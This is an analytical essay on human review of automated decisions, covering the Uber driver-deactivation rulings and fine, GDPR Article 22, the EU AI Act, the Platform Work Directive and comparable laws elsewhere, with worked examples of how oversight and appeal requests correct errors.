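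Uber said that software looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules, and that two employees in its risk team then decided whether to deactivate the driver's account. Internal protocols required them to examine other facts as well as the software's information. Both had to agree before Uber deactivated an account, according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted this explanation, found meaningful human intervention and rejected the drivers' claim.

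The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed that finding for three of the drivers on 4 April 2023. It held that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", as quoted by the barrister Turner (2023). Uber had not explained how its employees had influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that the company had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side. The fourth driver lost because Uber had held a personal interview with that driver before the deactivation, which made real human intervention plausible enough for the court.

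The district court had accepted a description of Uber's procedure, but the appeal court wanted to know what the employees had done in these particular cases. Uber lost because it failed to show that they had done more than confirm the software's suspicion, although the court did not establish that they had ignored the files. A company in the same position would therefore do well to record what each reviewer read, whom they contacted and why they agreed.

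The rule that two employees must agree shows why a description is not enough, because the same written procedure can produce very different results. If each employee independently recognises half of the false accusations, and either can stop a deactivation, together they prevent 75% of the wrongful deactivations. If both always follow the software, they always agree and prevent none.

An interview can bring in facts that the software lacks, such as a closed road that explains a detour. But it can be a formality if the interviewer has already decided, so the appeal court's inference was generous to Uber. Still, the fourth driver's case suggests that an organisation can strengthen a review it starts itself by asking the affected person for information before deciding.

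The finding about human involvement also determined who could get an explanation. The court ordered Uber to tell the three drivers which factors it had considered and how much weight each had, at an aggregate level. It ruled that trade secrets did not justify withholding everything. It rejected the fourth driver's request. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, criticises the court for limiting this right to solely automated decisions, because software can play a crucial part even when a human makes the final decision. In 2020, the Austrian data protection authority had already granted a request for information about a decision that was not solely automated.

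The drivers won their case but did not get a prompt answer. In October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court found that Uber had not complied with the order in the case of two drivers, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, published by the drivers' union ADCU.

### The fine of €824,990,000

On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 against Uber for deactivating drivers' accounts by software between 2018 and 2022. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, summarises the decision in EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The Dutch authority found two kinds of solely automated decision:

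- When the software suspected fraud, it deactivated the driver's account temporarily.
- When customers' ratings were too low, it deactivated the account temporarily, or permanently if the ratings stayed low.

Drivers could not earn money through Uber while their accounts were inactive, so the authority considered even the temporary deactivations significant enough for Article 22 to apply. It also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about its automated decisions. Uber has since stopped both violations.

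The 2023 case depended on whether two employees had done enough, but the fine is based on what *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French authority CNIL, calls a "complete absence of human intervention". The decision to fine is therefore a weaker guide to how much an employee must do than the size of the fine suggests. It gives more guidance on which decisions need human involvement, including suspensions that a company later lifts.

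Uber disputes the decision and calls the fine disproportionate. According to Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber said that its policies include human reviews and let drivers dispute suspensions. It said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it did not permanently deactivate those accounts without human review. It denied ever automating a permanent deactivation, including for low ratings. It also said that few drivers were affected, since 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021.

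Uber's statement that humans reviewed permanent deactivations for suspected fraud does not contradict the authority, which found only temporary automated deactivations in those cases. The two do disagree about permanent deactivations for low ratings. Uber's position on these is not entirely clear, because it also told DutchNews that it "no longer" uses automated systems alone to deactivate drivers permanently, according to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*. That may be loose wording, but it suggests that Uber once did.

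The 126 figure covers only one of the five years and leaves out everyone the software suspended temporarily. The authority has not published a total, so nobody outside the case can tell whether "few" is fair. The fine was not based only on the number of drivers. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) puts the fine at about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, a little under half of the legal maximum.

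Uber has appealed, and no court had given a final ruling by 8 October 2026, when the EDPB published its summary. The court may have to establish what happened to the low-rated drivers before it can consider whether the fine is proportionate.

### Can an objection afterwards replace a review beforehand?

Uber pointed out that drivers could dispute a suspension. But Monique Verdier, the Dutch authority's deputy chair, said in a statement quoted by PPC Land, "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being."

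Article 22 supports that answer, because offering a right to contest does not create an exception to the prohibition. The authority found that Uber had broken the prohibition, which implied that no exception covered the deactivations. Uber could therefore have reviewed every objection carefully and still have acted unlawfully towards the drivers, whether or not they objected.

Human review before a suspension also has a practical advantage. Suppose a driver who earns €150 a day is suspended for three days, and Uber takes two days to answer an objection. By then the driver has lost €300, and objecting can save at most the remaining €150. Uber argued in its defence that the suspensions were short, but that also makes objections a poor check on them. Hardly any drivers will find a dispute worth the trouble, so some false alarms will never be discovered.

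Reviewing a case before acting also has a drawback, because a driver who really is cheating can continue until someone opens the file. For suspected detours, that harm seems small. An employee could check the route within a few hours, and Uber could refund passengers who had paid too much. The argument for acting before a review is much stronger when the software detects a danger, such as signs that somebody else is driving under the account holder's name. Uber would still need one of the exceptions, and objections would be worth little unless it answered them within hours and paid drivers for lost work when the alarm was false.

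The failure to inform drivers further weakens Uber's defence, since it made objections less likely. The right to ask for human intervention in an automated decision is also not well known. In a survey by the Dutch authority, nearly two in five Dutch residents did not know they had it, PPC Land reports.

### Complaints through associations

The Dutch authority's investigation began with 171 French drivers who complained about Uber to the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights association. The association filed a collective complaint with the French authority in 2020 and added to it in 2021, so the drivers did not each have to act alone. Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands, so the Dutch authority took over the case under the GDPR's procedure for companies active in several countries. It worked with the French authority throughout.

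A request for human intervention concerns one decision, while the association's complaint led a regulator to examine how Uber's software had treated drivers over five years. The drivers who complained may have helped many others who did not. The complaint also covered poor information and transfers of data outside the EU, and it had already led to fines of €10 million in 2023 and €290 million in 2024, according to CNIL.

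The decision on automated deactivations came six years after the complaint, too late to substitute for a quick review, and an administrative fine does not pay drivers for the work they lost. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that had helped the drivers obtain their data, told Reuters it was preparing a class action for compensation.

Another collective case would extend the argument to much smaller decisions. The foundation WIE International has asked a Dutch court to rule that Uber breaks Article 22 when its software chooses which driver gets each trip and sets the pay for it, according to Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, a document in the Dutch courts' register. Nobody could review every trip offer while a passenger waits. If the court agrees, Uber will need an exception or will have to involve people differently, perhaps by having them decide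 on a driver's pay over a longer period. Uber could answer that a single offer has too small an effect to fall under Article 22, although thousands of offers together determine what a driver earns.

### Recruitment in 2027

Regulators can investigate without a complaint. On 11 November 2026 the EDPB announced that its coordinated enforcement action for 2027 will concern automated decision-making in recruitment, including decisions made with AI. National authorities that choose to take part will examine tools that screen candidates, focusing on the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions and the related right of access. The action will start during 2027.

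Recruitment is a sensible choice because rejected candidates are poorly placed to start a review. They usually receive a short refusal, cannot compare themselves with the other candidates, and may have applied elsewhere by the time an answer arrives. Employers also seldom have a reason to reconsider people they turned down.

The criteria do not clearly settle one common arrangement. Suppose 2,000 people apply for a job, software ranks them, and a recruiter reads the top 50 applications and invites five people to an interview. The recruiter may have the authority, competence, information, time and independence to judge those 50 properly. But unless the recruiter sometimes looks further down the list, the software alone rejects the other 1,950 candidates. An employer that called the whole process human-led because a recruiter made the final choice would be wrong about most of the applicants.

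## How other laws divide review between overseers and affected people

Laws elsewhere divide review between overseers and affected people in quite different ways. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other texts on the human role in public-sector algorithms. Twenty of them restrict solely automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that officials must keep their discretion, for instance by leaving judges free to depart from a risk score. The other seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

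Green identifies 20 texts that restrict solely automated decisions but counts safeguards for only 19, and does not explain the omission. Twelve of the 19 give the affected person an explicit right to human intervention after the decision. The other seven, from Argentina, Austria, France, Mauritius, Quebec, Slovenia and South Africa, do not. People in Austria, France and Slovenia still have their rights under Article 22(3) of the GDPR, so the lack of an explicit right in those texts matters mainly for decisions authorised by national law. The survey also includes bills, and some of the texts have since changed.

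### Overseers under the EU AI Act

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act, which AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) reproduces as adopted, concern "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including recruitment, credit scoring and deciding eligibility for public benefits. The Act does not cover software that only carries out rules written by people, so it probably would not cover Kela's automatic refusal for missing bank statements. Article 22 of the GDPR can still apply.

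Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops a high-risk system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) summarises the article as saying that overseers should be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, override an output and interrupt the system. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

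Neither article specifies which cases the overseers should open. An agency could review every refusal, set a confidence threshold, draw a random sample or leave the choice to its staff. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a watchlist, where at least two people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. This requirement doesn't apply to police, border or asylum work where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

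Dividing responsibility for oversight between provider and deployer leaves room for poor reviews. DLA Piper points out that providers can make oversight possible, but deployers control who reviews decisions, how much time reviewers have and how managers measure their productivity. For example, an employer could buy a recruitment tool with an excellent override function but give recruiters only 20 seconds to review each candidate.

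It is not yet clear how regulators will check for this. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), methods will probably range from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist would confirm that the recruitment tool has an override button. To learn whether recruiters use it on the right candidates, a regulator would need something like the planted errors that the Dutch data protection authority recommends.

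### Does the AI Act give anyone a right to human review?

One of the two protections the AI Act gives affected people is notice. Under Article 26(11), deployers that use an Annex III system to make or help make decisions about people must tell those people that they are using it. This addresses the first obstacle to any request, which is not knowing that software was involved.

Article 86 adds a right to an explanation. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of an Annex III system and the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. *EU AI Act Article 86*, from agentliability-eu.pages.dev, notes that the right covers decisions in which a human took part, unlike Article 22 of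 the GDPR. The right does not cover AI used as a safety component in critical infrastructure.

The AI Act gives no right to demand a human review. A person who receives an explanation under Article 86 and finds a mistake in it cannot use that article to make anyone reconsider the decision. Article 85 lets people complain to a market surveillance authority, but the authority checks whether the system complies with the Act and does not have to reopen the complainant's case. Article 27 requires some deployers, including public bodies, to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before using it and to describe their complaint mechanisms, but the description does not entitle anyone to a particular outcome. By contrast, the Digital Services Act gives users a right to complain and requires staff to supervise the answer.

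The GDPR lets affected people request human review only of solely automated decisions. If a lender's employee took a real part in refusing a loan, Article 86 of the AI Act would let the applicant find out how the model influenced that employee. But if the explanation mentions somebody else's debt, neither law obliges the lender to reconsider the application. A careful overseer might have spotted the error, but the AI Act gives the applicant no procedure for reporting it.

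### When the high-risk rules apply

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed most of them that summer. It did so in a separate regulation from the Digital Omnibus proposal on the GDPR, which is still under negotiation. The amending text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, sets new dates for the relevant parts of Chapter III of the AI Act:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit and benefits.
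- 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I.

According to the regulation, part of the Act was postponed because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. That part includes Articles 14 and 26, so until December 2027 deployers have no duty under the Act to appoint overseers or tell people about the system.

Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the regulation does not postpone it. The right to an explanation has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but a deployer has a good argument for refusing a request before December 2027. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the regulation postpones Article 6, which makes the uses in Annex III high-risk. An applicant could answer that Article 86 refers to the list in Annex III and that legislators would have named Article 86 if they had wanted to delay it. The deployer's argument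 seems stronger, because the list has no legal effect without Article 6.

If a high-risk system is already on the market before the relevant date, the Act will generally apply to its provider and deployers only once its design changes significantly. This exemption also covers later copies of the same model. An employer could therefore install a recruitment tool in 2029 and have no duty to appoint overseers, if the tool first went on sale before December 2027 and its design has not changed. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030, so someone refused a benefit by an existing system may have to wait until then for the Act's protection.

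### Both triggers in the Platform Work Directive

The EU's 2024 directive on platform work covers people who get jobs through apps, such as drivers and couriers. It requires human review of the most serious decisions even if no one requests it, and gives workers the right to request review of other decisions. It also covers decisions that software only supported, so a platform can't avoid the rules by involving an employee.

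Article 10 of the directive, as published on EUR-Lex, requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, or any other decision that does equivalent harm. The GDPR's exceptions for contracts and consent do not lift this requirement. Platforms that suspend accounts by software alone, as the Dutch authority found Uber had done, would break this rule even if the suspension lasted only a day.

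The directive makes no exception for emergencies. If software detects signs that a stranger is driving under someone else's account at 3 a.m., the platform can block the account immediately only if an employee is on duty. The article also sets no minimum for what the employee must do before agreeing with the software, so the Amsterdam drivers' dispute over "purely symbolic" reviews could recur under the new rule.

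Platforms must also evaluate the effect of individual automated decisions at least every two years, together with workers' representatives. Overseers can then find patterns that no single driver could see, such as lower pay for one group. If they find a high risk of discrimination or a breach of workers' rights, the platform must take steps to prevent such decisions, which may include changing the software or no longer using it. Overseers must have the authority to override decisions, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. This protection addresses the kind of pressure placed on reviewers at the Polish employment offices.

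Article 11 contains the part that workers have to start themselves:

1. The worker can ask for an explanation of any decision that software took or supported, and discuss it with a contact person who has the necessary competence and authority. For serious decisions, including suspensions and refusals to pay, the platform must give written reasons without a request, no later than the day the decision takes effect.
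2. The worker, or in many cases a representative, can ask the platform to review the decision.
3. The platform must send a reasoned written reply within two weeks of receiving the request.
4. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, offer compensation. It must also take steps to avoid such decisions in future.

The deadline for corrections is oddly drafted. The platform must correct a wrong decision "within two weeks of the adoption of the decision". If that means the original decision, a worker who asks for a review on day 10 could receive the reply on day 24, ten days after the correction was due. National legislators could solve this by counting the two weeks from the reply.

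Two weeks is half the time the GDPR normally allows for an answer, but the decision stays in force during that time. A suspended driver who normally earns €150 a day would lose €2,100 over the full 14 days. The rule that a human must make the original decision is therefore more valuable for suspensions, while the right to a review may matter more for a disputed fare.

National Law Review describes these requirements as going further than the AI Act. The clearest difference is that the affected person gets a right to review, which the AI Act lacks. However, Article 11 excludes workers who are also "business users" under an earlier EU regulation on online platforms. That term covers people who offer services to consumers through a platform in a professional capacity, so some self-employed drivers may not be able to use the review procedure. The rule on human decisions has no such exclusion.

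### Four member states on time

Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the 2 December 2026 deadline for member states to turn the directive into national law, according to Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. Haász cites a count by the news site EUobserver, published in Stawiska (2026), *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*. A day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) had counted three, without Lithuania, in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*.

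Haász reports that about ten of the other 23 states had completed consultations or published plans, and that Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had already met parts of the directive. On the day of the deadline, the European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026).

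The delay matters because a directive binds governments, and workers generally can't enforce it directly against a private company. If an app closes a courier's account in France or Germany this month, the courier still depends on the GDPR and existing national law. Simet and Bacciarelli cite an estimate that about 43 million people in the EU work through platforms. Most of them live in countries that missed the deadline.

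### The United Kingdom permits first and reviews on request

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. Rijo reports that on 5 February 2026 the UK replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which generally permit significant automated decisions if safeguards are in place.

Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement, and requires organisations to consider how far profiling produced the result. Article 22B keeps a restriction on sensitive data such as health records, which a solely automated decision may use only with explicit consent, or where a contract or law provides a basis and there is a substantial public interest. For permitted decisions, Article 22C requires the organisation to tell people about the decisions it has taken about them, and to enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest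 the result. Article 22D lets ministers issue regulations on several of these points, including what counts as meaningful human involvement.

The change most affects people who do not complain. The EU's Article 22 makes all 1,000 automatic refusals in the earlier example unlawful. A British company can now issue them lawfully if they involve no sensitive data, and can review only the 115 that people dispute.

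For some people, though, the British safeguards are clearer than the EU's because they also cover decisions authorised by law, which Article 22(3) of the GDPR leaves out. A British benefit claimant therefore has a right to human intervention under the data protection law itself.

The government argued that the old rule limited organisations to a few narrow grounds and left them unsure when they could automate decisions, which discouraged useful services. It considered the safeguards sufficient to protect people. Campaign groups such as Big Brother Watch and Open Rights Group opposed the change, mainly because it reversed the default and made individuals responsible for challenging decisions. They also worried that ministers could use their powers to make regulations that treat very limited human involvement as sufficient.

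The government's argument about uncertainty has some merit, because the meaning of "necessary for a contract" has also been disputed for years in the EU. But the government could have clarified the exceptions without removing the general restriction. Its case also depends on people using the safeguards, and the figures from health insurance and Michigan suggest that many won't.

Much now depends on how the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, interprets "meaningful". Its 2020 guidance, which Green quotes, said that a decision stays within the old Article 22 even if a human has "rubberstamped" it. The new definition uses the same idea, so an organisation that relies on token reviews should still have to offer the safeguards. Under the old law the same organisation might have been breaking a prohibition, so it now risks less by admitting that its decisions are automated, which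 could make some companies more honest with applicants.

### California lets businesses choose between an opt-out and an appeal

California's rules on automated decision-making technology apply from 1 January 2027 to larger businesses that use it for significant decisions about finance, housing, education, employment or healthcare. The state's privacy regulator completed the rules in July 2025, and the Office of Administrative Law approved them that September, according to Rijo. The rules do not cover government agencies, so they do not help someone refused a public benefit.

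The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They do not apply if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the software's output, analyses it together with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. These criteria resemble those of the European authorities, but do not explicitly require that the reviewer have enough time.

A covered business must notify people before it uses the technology on them and must normally let them opt out. Someone who opts out gets a decision made without the technology. People have to choose before they know what the software would decide, as German taxpayers do when they enter code 500.

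A business can replace the opt-out with a human appeal. It must appoint a reviewer who understands the software's output and has the authority to overturn the decision, and let the person submit supporting information. Certain uses in hiring, admissions and the allocation of work are also exempt from the opt-out if the business meets other conditions, including that the technology works as intended and does not unlawfully discriminate.

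Suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications and its software refuses 2,000. If 5% of all applicants opt out, staff decide 500 cases from scratch, most of which the software would have approved. If the lender offers an appeal instead, and 11.5% of those refused use it, staff review 230 cases. An appeal therefore takes less staff time and directs staff to decisions that applicants think are wrong.

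But the two options protect different applicants. An opt-out prevents a wrongful refusal for someone who knows in advance that software is likely to misread their circumstances, such as a musician with irregular income. An appeal helps people who discover an error afterwards. Since the business chooses which option to offer, and an appeal is probably cheaper, many Californians may never be able to opt out.

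### Colorado's appeal after an adverse decision

Colorado's 2024 act on high-risk AI covered systems that made a consequential decision, such as one about a job or a loan, or were a substantial factor in it. The act could therefore apply even when a human took part in the decision. Deployers had to assess the system's impact and review the system each year for discrimination, which are tasks for overseers.

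After an adverse decision, the deployer also had to give the consumer the reasons, a chance to correct wrong personal data and a chance to appeal. The appeal had to allow human review "if technically feasible", unless an appeal was not in the consumer's best interest, for example because delay could endanger someone's life. An appeal would have helped the rejected borrower, whom the AI Act leaves with only an explanation. The words "technically feasible" are puzzling in a rule about having a person read a file. A deployer might have used them to excuse building a system with no way to change a result.

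In 2025 the legislature postponed the act's start from February to 30 June 2026, and the governor and business groups pressed for a narrower replacement. The 2024 text is a useful model for writing such a right, but it may not reflect what a Coloradan can demand today.

### Refusal, a hearing or a review in four other jurisdictions

Brazil's data protection law gives people the right to request a review of solely automated decisions that affect their interests, including decisions about their credit profile. An earlier version required a natural person to carry out the review. Lawmakers tried to restore that requirement in 2019, but President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed it. A company can therefore argue that a review by a second program satisfies the law. Green's list of laws without an explicit right to human intervention nevertheless omits Brazil's, which suggests that the count of 12 is slightly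 too high.

In Quebec, under rules in force since September 2023, a company must inform people when it makes a decision exclusively by automated means. On request, it must disclose the data, reasons and main factors behind the decision. The company must also give the person an opportunity to present observations to an employee who is in a position to review the decision, but the rules don't give the person a right to a new decision.

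South Korea lets people refuse a fully automated decision that significantly affects their rights or duties. The organisation must then stop applying the decision or have a human process the case again, unless it has a justifiable reason not to. People cannot refuse if the decision rests on consent, a contract or a law, though they can still ask for an explanation. This right to refuse is close to Tosoni's reading of Article 22 as a right that the person has to invoke.

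China's 2021 Personal Information Protection Law also gives a right to refuse. When an automated decision has a major influence on a person's rights and interests, they can demand an explanation, and they can reject the decision if it was made only by automated means. The law does not expressly entitle them to have a human reconsider the case. Companies must assess the effects of automated decision-making beforehand, so some oversight happens even if nobody refuses.

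### Green's objection to human oversight rules

All these laws are based on the assumption that a human can correct the software's mistakes. Green argues that this assumption is mostly false and that rules built on it can make matters worse. The article cites experiments in which people followed bad recommendations and rejected good ones, as well as studies of American judges who overrode risk scores mainly to detain more defendants.

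On this view, a right to request human intervention has two problems. People have to act after the decision has harmed them, and many have "neither the means nor knowledge" to do so. Even when they get a reviewer, the reviewer is "unlikely to produce better decisions in most settings".

The more original part of Green's argument is that a promise of human oversight can lead legislators and the public to accept a system that is too unreliable to use alone. Green cites *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score when sentencing, as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But there is no reason to use a score unless it may change some sentences, and if it may, the court needed to ask whether it was good enough.

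Oversight rules can also shift blame onto the people who use a system. After Detroit police wrongfully arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators. The investigators had done poor work, but they had not chosen the software, which the chief had admitted was wrong 96% of the time.

Green proposes "institutional oversight" as an alternative, in two stages:

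1. Before using an algorithm, an agency justifies it in writing. It has to show that the use does not cross a red line, that the algorithm is trustworthy and that the decision does not need more human discretion than the plan allows. If the agency relies on human overseers, it needs evidence that they improve the results, preferably from experiments with ordinary people and then with professionals.
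2. The public or an elected body reviews the justification and decides whether to approve it. One model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

For a travel discount based only on age, this process might approve an almost fully automated system, because the decision needs little discretion. For parole, it would normally favour a human decision, assisted by an algorithm only if research showed the algorithm helped. The AI Act has some similar elements, including impact assessments for some deployers and a list of banned uses. It does not require public approval or experiments to test whether overseers catch errors.

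The evidence on overseers is more mixed than it was in 2022. Green mentioned the Allegheny County screeners as an exception, and the MASAI trial has since added encouraging results from breast screening. Green also accepts that better training and design could improve oversight, and doesn't propose letting algorithms run without human oversight.

The argument is weakest for reviews that an affected person requests. In most of the cited experiments, people saw the algorithm's output and little new information. Someone who disputes a refusal can supply a missing payslip, which makes the reviewer's task much easier. Institutional oversight cannot replace these reviews, because even a well-tested, publicly approved system will sometimes use the wrong person's income.

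Michigan's fraud system is evidence for both sides. Human review cleared most people who appealed, but the agency kept running a system that should never have passed a serious test, which is the danger Green describes.

Public approval may also legitimise a bad system. A council can approve a fraud detector that mostly affects people who seldom vote or attend hearings, and the agency can then cite the vote when someone complains. Green acknowledges that strong public participation is still hard to achieve. The requirement for evidence seems the more valuable half of the proposal because it would be useful no matter who makes the final decision.

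### The laws side by side

In this table, "before" and "after" refer to the moment when a decision takes effect.

| Law | What starts a review | When | Who must act | What the person can demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | The prohibition, or a request if the contract or consent exception applies | Before under the prohibition, after on request | Controller | Human intervention, a hearing and a challenge, under those two exceptions |
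| EU AI Act | The deployer's arrangements for oversight | During use, from December 2027 for Annex III systems | Provider designs for oversight, deployer assigns overseers | Notice and an explanation, but no review |
| EU Platform Work Directive | The law for account restrictions and closures, a request for automated or software-supported decisions | Before for accounts, after on request with a reply in two weeks | Platform | Explanation, review and correction |
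| UK Articles 22A to 22D | Usually a request | After | Controller | Information, a hearing, human intervention and a challenge |
| California | An opt-out, or an appeal if the business offers one instead | Before for an opt-out, after for an appeal | Business | A decision without the technology, or a human appeal |
| Colorado, 2024 act as passed | An appeal against an adverse decision | After | Deployer | Reasons, correction and an appeal, with human review if technically feasible |
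| Brazil | A request | After | Controller | A review, not expressly by a human |
| Quebec | A request to be heard | After | Company | Reasons and a hearing before an employee who can review the decision |
| South Korea | A refusal | After | Controller | Human reprocessing or an end to the decision's use, with exceptions |
| China | A refusal | Not specified | Organisation handling the data | An explanation and the right to refuse a solely automated decision |

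## How the two triggers can be combined

Political scientists have studied a similar choice in how the US Congress supervises government agencies. Legislators can inspect a sample of an agency's work on their own initiative, or they can give citizens and interest groups ways to complain and step in when somebody does. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, called the inspections "police patrols" and the complaint system "fire alarms". They argued that Congress only seemed to neglect its agencies because critics were looking for inspections when legislators relied on complaints.

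### Why legislators prefer alarms

McCubbins and Schwartz assumed that legislators want credit from potential supporters. A legislator on patrol spends most of the time on decisions that upset nobody, and misses some that did upset people because a patrol covers only a sample. With an alarm, the legislator hears from someone who has a grievance and will be grateful for help. An alarm also requires little from the legislator, since the people who complain, the agencies and the courts do most of the work.

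Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, point out that direct monitoring takes time and defeats one of the main reasons for delegating work. An agency has the same problem if its staff recheck everything the software decides. But patrols take less staff time than they did in 1984, because staff can use a risk score to choose which 500 files to open.

The assumption about motives fits much less well. A legislator who wants votes loses little by overlooking harm that nobody complains about, while an agency owes a correct decision to every applicant. Shifting the burden to the person who complains helps the legislator, but it gives someone refused a benefit a reason not to ask for review.

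Fire-alarm oversight also depends on somebody watching. Bawn (1994), in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, contrasts organised interests, which have the expertise to understand an agency's proposals, with unorganised ones, which must first work to understand them. A refused applicant is usually unorganised, with no trade association to read the software's documentation.

Congress can respond to an alarm by changing the agency's rules or budget, which affects everyone the agency deals with. A request under Article 22(3) of the GDPR obliges the organisation to review one decision. The request works as a fire alarm only if the organisation has some way of using that decision to find others like it.

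### Who sounds the alarm, and what it does to officials

Researchers have since questioned how far Congress relies on complaints and how well complaints work. Selin (2023) reports in *Keeping tabs on the executive* that Congress oversees agencies much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had assumed. Complaints are useless if nobody responds to them, yet Hall and Miler (2008) note that researchers know far less about when individual legislators intervene than about the procedures that let people complain.

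The person who complains may also mislead the reviewer. Bawn lists three grounds on which Lupia and McCubbins would trust a report: making it takes effort or money, lying carries a penalty, or the informant is known to share the listener's goals. A benefit applicant and an agency often want different things, but asking for a review takes effort and false statements can have legal consequences. Documents such as payslips help even more, because a reviewer can easily check the applicant's claims against them. Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, similarly conclude that voters can learn a lot from an election challenger's accusations if the accusations are very easy to check.

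A harder problem is that complaints come from one side. Prendergast (2003), in *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency*, shows that when the public supervises officials through complaints, the officials may give people what they ask for just to avoid trouble. Chicago Booth's *Inefficiency Is a Matter of Perspective* describes his follow-up work on the Los Angeles police. Until 1997 the department typically investigated 50% to 70% of complaints against officers. From 1998 it investigated all of them and imposed heavier penalties. Complaints rose from 1,912 in 1997 to 5,280 in 1999, and narcotics arrests fell by half between 1998 and 2001. Officers apparently began to "drive and wave", staying in the car where they would once have stopped a suspect. The department also had a corruption scandal in those years, so the new procedure may not explain the whole drop in arrests.

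The managers who set the software's thresholds might worry about complaints. If their performance targets count only reversed refusals, they can improve their figures by making the software approve more doubtful applications. This would reduce wrong refusals and requests for review but increase wrong grants, which nobody would complain about.

Prendergast suggests paying more attention where complaints are lacking. This is more useful here than his suggestion to ignore some legitimate complaints, which an agency can hardly do to people who have a right to an answer. If 12% of refused applicants ask for review nationally and only 1% do in one district, overseers could draw extra files from that district. The low rate might mean that decisions there are unusually good, or that the refusal letters are unusually bad.

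Too many alarms also cause trouble. Cameron and Gordon describe research on US appeal courts, where a dissenting judge can alert the Supreme Court when a colleague departs from its doctrine. If a judge dissents over every marginal disagreement, the Supreme Court learns to ignore that judge's dissents. A review office that receives mostly unfounded requests could likewise start to ignore requests, including justified ones.

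### What a combination corrects

A hypothetical agency illustrates the combined effect of the two triggers. Its software makes 10,000 decisions, of which 2,000 are refusals, 300 of them wrong, and 8,000 are grants, 200 of them wrong.

Overseers review 500 flagged cases, which contain 100 of the wrong refusals and 80 of the wrong grants. They catch 70% of the errors and overturn no correct decisions, so they correct 70 refusals and 56 grants, or 126 errors. That leaves 230 people wrongly refused. If 12% of them ask for review and all succeed, their requests correct about 28 more errors. Of the 1,700 people rightly refused, 3% also ask for review, which adds 51 requests that fail.

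Together the two triggers correct 154 of the 500 errors, or 31%. The table compares this result with two improvements the agency might consider. In the middle column, twice as many people in each group request a review. In the last column, requests stay at the original rates, but overseers catch 90% of the errors in the flagged files.

| | Starting point | Twice the request rate | Overseers catch 90% |
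|---|---|---|---|
| Errors overseers correct | 126 | 126 | 162 |
| Errors requests correct | 28 | 55 | 25 |
| Total corrected, out of 500 | 154 | 181 | 187 |
| Wrong refusals left | 202 | 175 | 185 |
| Wrong grants left | 144 | 144 | 128 |
| Requests that fail | 51 | 102 | 51 |

Of the two changes, only better reviewing reduces wrong grants, and it corrects slightly more errors overall, but doubling the request rate helps more of the people who were wrongly refused. Even if every wrongly refused person asked for review and won, the agency would correct 356 errors, and the 144 wrong grants would remain. To find those, it would have to flag different cases or sample the grants.

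Requests cost the agency less per corrected error than flagged cases do. At €20 a review, the agency spends €10,000 on flagged cases, or about €79 for each error corrected, and €1,580 on requests, or about €56. But if asking also costs each applicant €40 in time and trouble, the full cost of a correction on request is nearly €170. The saving that McCubbins and Schwartz attributed to fire alarms comes partly from not counting the complainants' costs.

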